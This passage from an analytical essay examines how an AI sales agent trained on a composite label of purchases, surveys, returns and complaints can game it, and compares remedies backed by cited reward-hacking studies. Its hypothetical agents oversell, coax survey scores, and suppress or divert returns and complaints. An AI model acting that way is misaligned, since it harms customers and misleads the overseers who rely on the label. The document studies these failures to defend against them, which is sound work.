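The correlation between the label and customer value falls from 0.98 under the old agent to −0.17 under the new one. Per 100 conversations, the label rises from 8.1 to 28, while customer value falls from 7.9 to −12. The firm's analysts measured 0.98 correctly, and ten times as many conversations with the old agent would have given them the same result.

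Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five simulated settings. They trained agents on the proxy alone and also with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. These are the true rewards, where higher is better and each row has its own scale:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
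| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

All five proxies correlated with the true reward at first, but unrestricted training on each made the true reward worse than under the base policy. With the right penalty for moving away from the base policy, training on the same proxies improved the true reward somewhat. However, the researchers could choose the best penalty strength because they knew the true reward. A firm would have to guess, or pay for an independent measure of customer value. Liu and colleagues go further and train the agent against the worst true reward that fits the measured correlation.

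### Better than a single signal

A defender of composites can accept most of this argument. No firm trains its agent with unlimited optimisation pressure, and the alternative to a flawed composite is usually a purchase-only label with worse flaws. A composite is worth using if it leaves customers better off than a single signal would at the pressure the firm actually applies, even if an agent can still exploit it. Airbnb, for example, cut the number of bookings that needed customer support by adding a penalty to its ranking score.

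Skalse and colleagues leave room for this position. They suggest limiting optimisation or the set of policies, and they call for work on when hackable proxies are safe enough. Laidlaw and colleagues also found support for it, since an imperfect proxy was useful in all five settings when the agent stayed close to familiar behaviour.

A sceptic would reply that each component adds another way to score as well as another check. Li and colleagues define a failure that comes from combining rewards rather than from any one reward. Besides their experiments with two rewards, they trained models on three at once, for correct, short and negative maths answers. When they simply added the rewards, the models exploited both of the extra ones and became much less accurate. The third reward gave the models another shortcut without stopping them from using the second.

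This reply works best against components that can add points, such as surveys, where an agent can collect top scores from people who bought nothing. Returns and complaints only subtract points, so an agent that suppresses all of them only regains the score it would have had on purchases alone. A label made of purchases and deductions might therefore seem unable to do worse than purchases alone.

But customers can be worse off under the composite than under the simpler label, because only an agent that loses points for returns has a reason to obstruct them. This happens if the composite fails to deter overselling and also leads the agent to suppress bad signals, as in the earlier comparison of three agents.

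### Observations that would favour each side

A firm could collect some of the facts in dispute. It could train one copy of its agent on purchases and another on L, save both at several stages, and try each saved version on a random group of customers. Interviewers would later tell a sample of these customers about cheaper or more suitable options and ask how they had fared.

| Observation | Side it favours |
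| --- | --- |
| At the stage where the firm would normally stop, customers of the agent trained on L are better off | Composite |
| Adding a component delays the point at which customer value starts to fall | Composite |
| Attempts to suppress one signal make another worse | Composite |
| The label keeps rising after customer value has peaked, and the peak comes no later with more components | Sceptic |
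| The agent trained on L oversells as much as the other and also obstructs returns | Sceptic |
| Each new component leads to a new tactic within a few rounds of training | Sceptic |

The comparison has to use equal optimisation pressure, which the number of training steps measures only roughly. Wahi shows that even the distance between the old and new behaviour doesn't settle which method is more vulnerable, since a large change may be harmless and a small one may exploit an error in the score. A more capable model may also find a tactic in its first thousand conversations that its predecessor never found. A firm that saw the composite perform better with one model would therefore need to repeat the test when it replaced that model, even if the label and training budget stayed the same.

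## Which changes to the label make gaming harder

A change that stops one kind of gaming may do nothing about another. If the firm scores an agent by the worst component of the label, the agent gains less from chasing survey scores while returns rise, but it can still sell a warranty that the customer doesn't need and nobody questions. The table shows what each remedy can do.

| Remedy | Effort going to the easiest component | Harms that all the signals miss | Events after the window closes | Suppressed or diverted complaints and returns |
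| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different aggregation rule, or limits on each component | Reduces it | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Training against the worst plausible reward | Reduces it if the behaviour is unfamiliar | Same | Same | Same |
| Calls to silent customers | Can detect it | Only if the caller explains the alternatives | Little effect | Can detect them |
| Expert audits | Can detect it | Can detect them | Can predict some | Can detect them |
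| Complaints to outside bodies | Little effect | Little effect | Can detect some | Can detect some |
| A small group of customers followed for years | Can detect it | Only if interviewers explain the alternatives | Can detect them | Can detect them |

### Combining the signals differently

Suppose a shop scores its agents from 0 to 1 on each component, where 1 is best. One agent gets 0.6 on every component. Another gets 0.9 on purchases and surveys, 0.6 on complaints and 0.2 on returns.

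| Aggregation rule | Even agent | Uneven agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum with equal weights (the average) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Average, with each mark capped at 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gate: the purchase mark, if returns and complaints both reach 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |

Only the plain average favours the uneven agent. The rules also differ in which improvements they reward. Suppose the uneven agent can either raise its survey mark to 1 by coaxing customers or raise its returns mark to 0.25 by matching products better. Coaxing adds twice as much to the average as better matching does. Under the minimum and the cap, only better matching raises the score. Under the product, coaxing raises it by 11% and better matching by 25%. The gate rewards neither, because a returns mark of 0.25 still fails, so it gives an agent far below the threshold no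 guidance on how to reach it.

All these rules depend on how the firm sets its marks. If the purchase mark is the share of conversations that end in a sale, it may be only about 0.1. It would then be the lowest mark, and taking the minimum would reward only more selling.

Language-model developers have also used minimums. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes work that combined reward models trained on the same feedback with different random seeds, either by taking the lowest score or by applying a larger penalty when the models disagreed. Those models all estimate the same thing, so one low score suggests that the others may be wrong. The parts of a customer label measure different things, so a low survey score from a customer who kept the kettle she bought may only mean that she disliked the chat.

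Training usually scores single conversations, and for each one the customer either kept the product or didn't. If a purchase, a kept product and the absence of a complaint each count as 1, then taking the minimum, multiplying the values and applying the gate all produce the same label, which is 1 if the customer buys the product and keeps it without complaining, and 0 otherwise.

That label still depends on the return and complaint records. The next table applies it to the three invented agents from the section on suppression, assuming that no customer both returned something and complained.

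| | Honest agent | Overselling agent | Overselling agent that also suppresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated label | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| L | 19 | 19 | 34 |
| Customer value | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The gate ranks the agents in reverse order of customer value. A failed sale scores the same as no sale, so an agent loses nothing by making a sale that might fail. An unhappy customer who gives up on a return also counts as a success. If the firm deducted 4 points for each sale that failed the gate, the honest agent and the suppressing one would tie at 5 points. A larger deduction would put the honest agent ahead, but its sales would then earn less than 0.25 points each on average, leaving it little reason to sell.

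Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe another weakness of weighted sums in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, a paper on image generators. Developers usually push every image towards the same total reward, although some requests allow higher rewards than others. Ba and colleagues argue that this leads to reward hacking on some requests whatever the weights. A shop would be doing the equivalent if it expected as many points from a customer who is checking the opening hours as from one who wants a sofa.

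Their method sets a separate target for each request. It generates several images, discards any image if another scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one, and trains the generator towards the rest. They report that 48% of images beat a baseline on every reward when there were two rewards, and 17% when there were four. People preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

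A firm could similarly count the product categories in which a new agent beats the old one on every component. This would expose an agent that raises survey scores but also increases returns. It wouldn't expose an agent that suppresses returns, since every component may improve.

### Limits on each component

A component may be a good measure until the agent raises it past some point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for that point in a composite reward in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward meant to reflect people's preferences.

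Researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, using a score with two components. One component measured how closely the model's wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of the text. When they trained on either component alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the component's value when quality starts to fall the "proxy point".

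The two components were correlated, so the researchers also fitted a surface that predicted quality from both together. The surface peaked at a different point from the pair of proxy points they had found separately, and using that peak as the target gave better results. For a shop, a level of survey scores that is safe in one label may therefore be unsafe in another. If training on purchases already makes the agent more flattering, survey scores may stop reflecting satisfaction sooner.

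Moskovitz and colleagues then let the weights change during training. A shop that wanted to keep returns at or below 10% could use the same idea:

new weight on returns = old weight + step × (return rate − 10%)

With a step of 5 and a return rate of 14%, the deduction for a return grows by 0.2 points each round. Once the return rate falls below 10%, the deduction shrinks until it reaches zero.

The two best versions kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each component to reach its target. Both produced better text than training with fixed weights, even when the fixed-weight method had the same number of preliminary runs. One of them stayed more stable than fixed weights when training ran three times as long as planned. A version that maximised the components up to a ceiling did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

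The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too high pushed the components past their useful range, while setting them 10% too low brought faster progress at first but a lower final result. The version with the slightly better final result required components to match their targets exactly, so a component's weight could become negative when it exceeded its target. In a shop, a negative weight on survey scores could reward an agent for making satisfied customers less happy. A firm would do better to stop rewarding higher survey scores once they reach the target.

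The experiment covered one task and two components, and nobody rated the text. Finding the targets also required some access to the true objective, which for a shop would mean measuring customer value. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a comparison, but with only one reward model, so there were no components that could shift each other's proxy points. The adaptive weights in the 2026 maths experiments, which follow a different rule, helped some models much more than others.

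An agent can also game a limit on an average. It can keep the return rate within a 10% limit by obstructing returns, or by serving most customers well and overselling to a few.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues also turn their lower bound on customer value, described in the section on shared blind spots, into a training method. The method assumes that the correlation between the label and the true reward under the old agent is known, and considers every reward with that correlation to the label. Training aims to make the new agent's worst result across these rewards as good as possible.

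A formula gives the worst-case reward, so the method doesn't need a second model as an adversary. If an agent could raise its label by the same amount by using a familiar tactic more often or by making a rare one common, the method would favour the familiar tactic because its bound is higher.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same five simulated settings. In the table, 0 is the base policy's result, higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

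| Setting | True reward, penalty | True reward, robust method | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, robust method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin doses | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot replies | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

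The robust method had the better worst case in every setting, as expected, because it trains for that. It did better on the true reward in two settings and worse in three. For chatbot replies, its improvement was about a third smaller. Its worst cases were still below zero, so it never guaranteed that the new policy would beat the old one.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This suits a label such as L because training then guards against every plausible set of weights. In the traffic and pandemic settings, this version's worst case was above zero (0.20 and 0.65) when the reward used only the proxy's features. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features, some of which training had ignored, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A shop would have the same problem with harms that none of the label's components records, such as needless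 warranties.

The method also needs a value for the correlation, and a bad choice can make the policy worse. In a tomato-watering task, the base policy scored 5.96 on the original scale. Training with a correlation of 0.4 raised this to 8.24, but training with 0.7 lowered it to 0.16. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating it from cases where the true reward is known. If experts judged 200 of the old agent's conversations and found a correlation of 0.6 with the label, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.68, and a cautious firm could use 0.50.

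### Evidence that the agent can't steer

Phoning a random sample of silent buyers would help the firm rank the two versions of an agent in the section on signals. For version A, 10% of buyers had answered the survey, with an average of 0.80, and for version B, 40% had answered, with an average of 0.50. Suppose the calls show that silent buyers average 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B:

A: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

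B: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38

B is therefore better, although A had the higher survey average. The firm still has to guess about customers who won't answer the phone. Someone other than the agent has to choose whom to call. A caller who only asks whether the customer is happy won't find out that she overpaid.

Expert audits can find such cases. Suppose 15% of the old agent's sales don't suit the customer, and the firm wants to know whether the new agent's rate has risen to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sales to audit for each agent is

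7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen chance of detection and significance level. At 15 minutes per sale, auditing both agents would take about 450 hours. If earlier audits had established the 15% rate precisely, the firm would need to audit only about 430 sales from the new agent.

The firm needs a larger sample if the experts make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of unsuitable sales and wrongly flag 10% of suitable ones, they will report rates of 20.5% and 24% instead of 15% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, so the firm needs about 2,200 audits per agent.

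Random audits are also poor at finding harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of customers are easily misled, and the new agent makes unsuitable sales to 60% of them and 15% of everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 15.9%, and the firm would need about 25,000 audits per agent to detect the increase. If it knew which group to check, about 20 audits per agent within that group might be enough. It could therefore be worth auditing more of the sales to customers who are struggling financially, for example.

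Complaints made outside the firm help when an agent diverts customers away from the firm's own complaint system. Trading standards offices, dispute services and card companies keep records that the agent can't edit. But few problems reach these organisations. On the UK survey's figures, consumers take about 4% of their problems to a dispute resolution service. If unsuitable sales follow that pattern, an increase in their share from 15% to 20% of an agent's sales would raise the number of dispute cases from about six to eight per 1,000 sales, and the firm would need nearly 30,000 sales per agent to detect the change. Outside complaints are more useful as leads than as a measure, since one detailed case can show an auditor what to look for.

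To detect harms that take years to appear, the firm can follow a small random group of customers. If it makes 100 sales a day and follows 2% of the buyers, it will need 15 months to recruit 900 people. That is too slow for comparing versions of an agent the firm replaces every month, but the firm can still find out which kinds of sale go wrong after two years, check whether the label scored them well, and audit new agents for the same pattern.

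Interviews may also change what customers do. A customer who learns from one that she overpaid may complain, so the firm should leave interviewed customers out of the training label.

### Measures kept out of training

A measure gives independent evidence only while the firm doesn't train on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high reward-model score is not enough and recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Javo's developers did something similar with returns and complaints.

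Repeated selection can make a held-out measure unreliable too. Suppose a firm audits 500 sales from each of 20 versions, and 15% of every version's sales are unsuitable. The lowest audited rate will be about 12% by chance alone. The firm should audit a fresh sample from the version with the lowest rate before concluding that it is better. If the firm keeps choosing versions by audit results, it will also favour agents whose transcripts look good to its auditors.

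The firm can look for weaknesses in the label before training starts. Manheim recommends imagining how people could game a proposed metric, then changing the metric or adding conditions to the reward. He warns against going so far that the metric dictates exactly how to do the work. A rule that every agent must ask five questions, for example, would waste the time of a customer who knows what she wants.

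### Secrecy and changing weights

Keeping the formula secret makes gaming harder because people can't aim at details they don't know. Manheim argues that a secret metric can still motivate people who understand the goal, because they will work on whatever they expect it to reward. A secret metric works best when the organisation uses it once and then changes it, like an exam with new questions each year.

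He also gives several reasons why secrecy fails. People learn what counts by watching who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on the metric may reveal it. Secret rewards can seem unfair, and they don't motivate people who don't understand the goal. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing when a firm gives complaints almost no weight. Airbnb keeps its ranking weights secret for business reasons, so its secrecy isn't evidence that hiding the weights prevents gaming.

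Keeping the formula secret does very little against an agent that the firm trains on the label. L has four weights, so anyone who sees the records and scores of four suitably different conversations can calculate them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent directly using thousands of scored conversations, so the agent doesn't need to work out the formula. Secrecy is more useful against a supplier that wants to tune its agent before a trial, or an agent that would plan around the formula if its instructions included it.

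Changing the weights at random has a similar limitation. If the survey weight switches between 0.2 and 0.8 from one batch to the next, averaging 0.5, an agent trained on the weighted sum will learn roughly what it would have learnt from a constant weight of 0.5, with more noise. Manheim expects randomisation to make gaming less rewarding. This is plausible for a supplier deciding whether to spend months building a feature that coaxes customers into giving better survey scores. He adds that an organisation can compare the effects of different weights by assigning them to different groups.

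The firm can also settle some of the weights after the results are in. If suppliers know that it may discard a component that looks manipulated, they have less reason to manipulate it. Manheim objects that this delays feedback and gives whoever chooses the weights room for favouritism. He suggests a transparent process run by someone without a direct stake. Facebook changed its weight on angry reactions after the fact, but only to repair a harm it had already found.

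### Less optimisation pressure

A flawed label can still help if the firm doesn't push too hard. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies to one prompt. The original model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, and training changes the probabilities according to

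new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ λ)

A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The table assumes a spurious score of 1 for the third reply and 0 for the others, so the worst reply has the highest reward.

| Optimisation | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
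| λ = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation improves quality because it mostly replaces the second reply with the first. Stronger optimisation makes the third reply common. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a firm can't use the label to find the best λ and would have to audit each setting.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the usual penalty for KL divergence from the original model has not been enough on its own to prevent reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists limits on the reward itself and indicators of when to stop training. All of these measures also prevent some real improvement, because the firm can't tell in advance which further changes would have helped customers.

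Manheim's version for human staff rewards them for reaching a standard instead of for getting the highest score. He expects salespeople with a fixed target to be less likely to alienate customers with aggressive tactics. But limits can become targets too. He cites Steven Shorrock's example of airlines, which had to limit their crews' working hours and then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Similarly, if a shop penalises returns only above 10%, its agent may oversell until its return rate is just under 10%.
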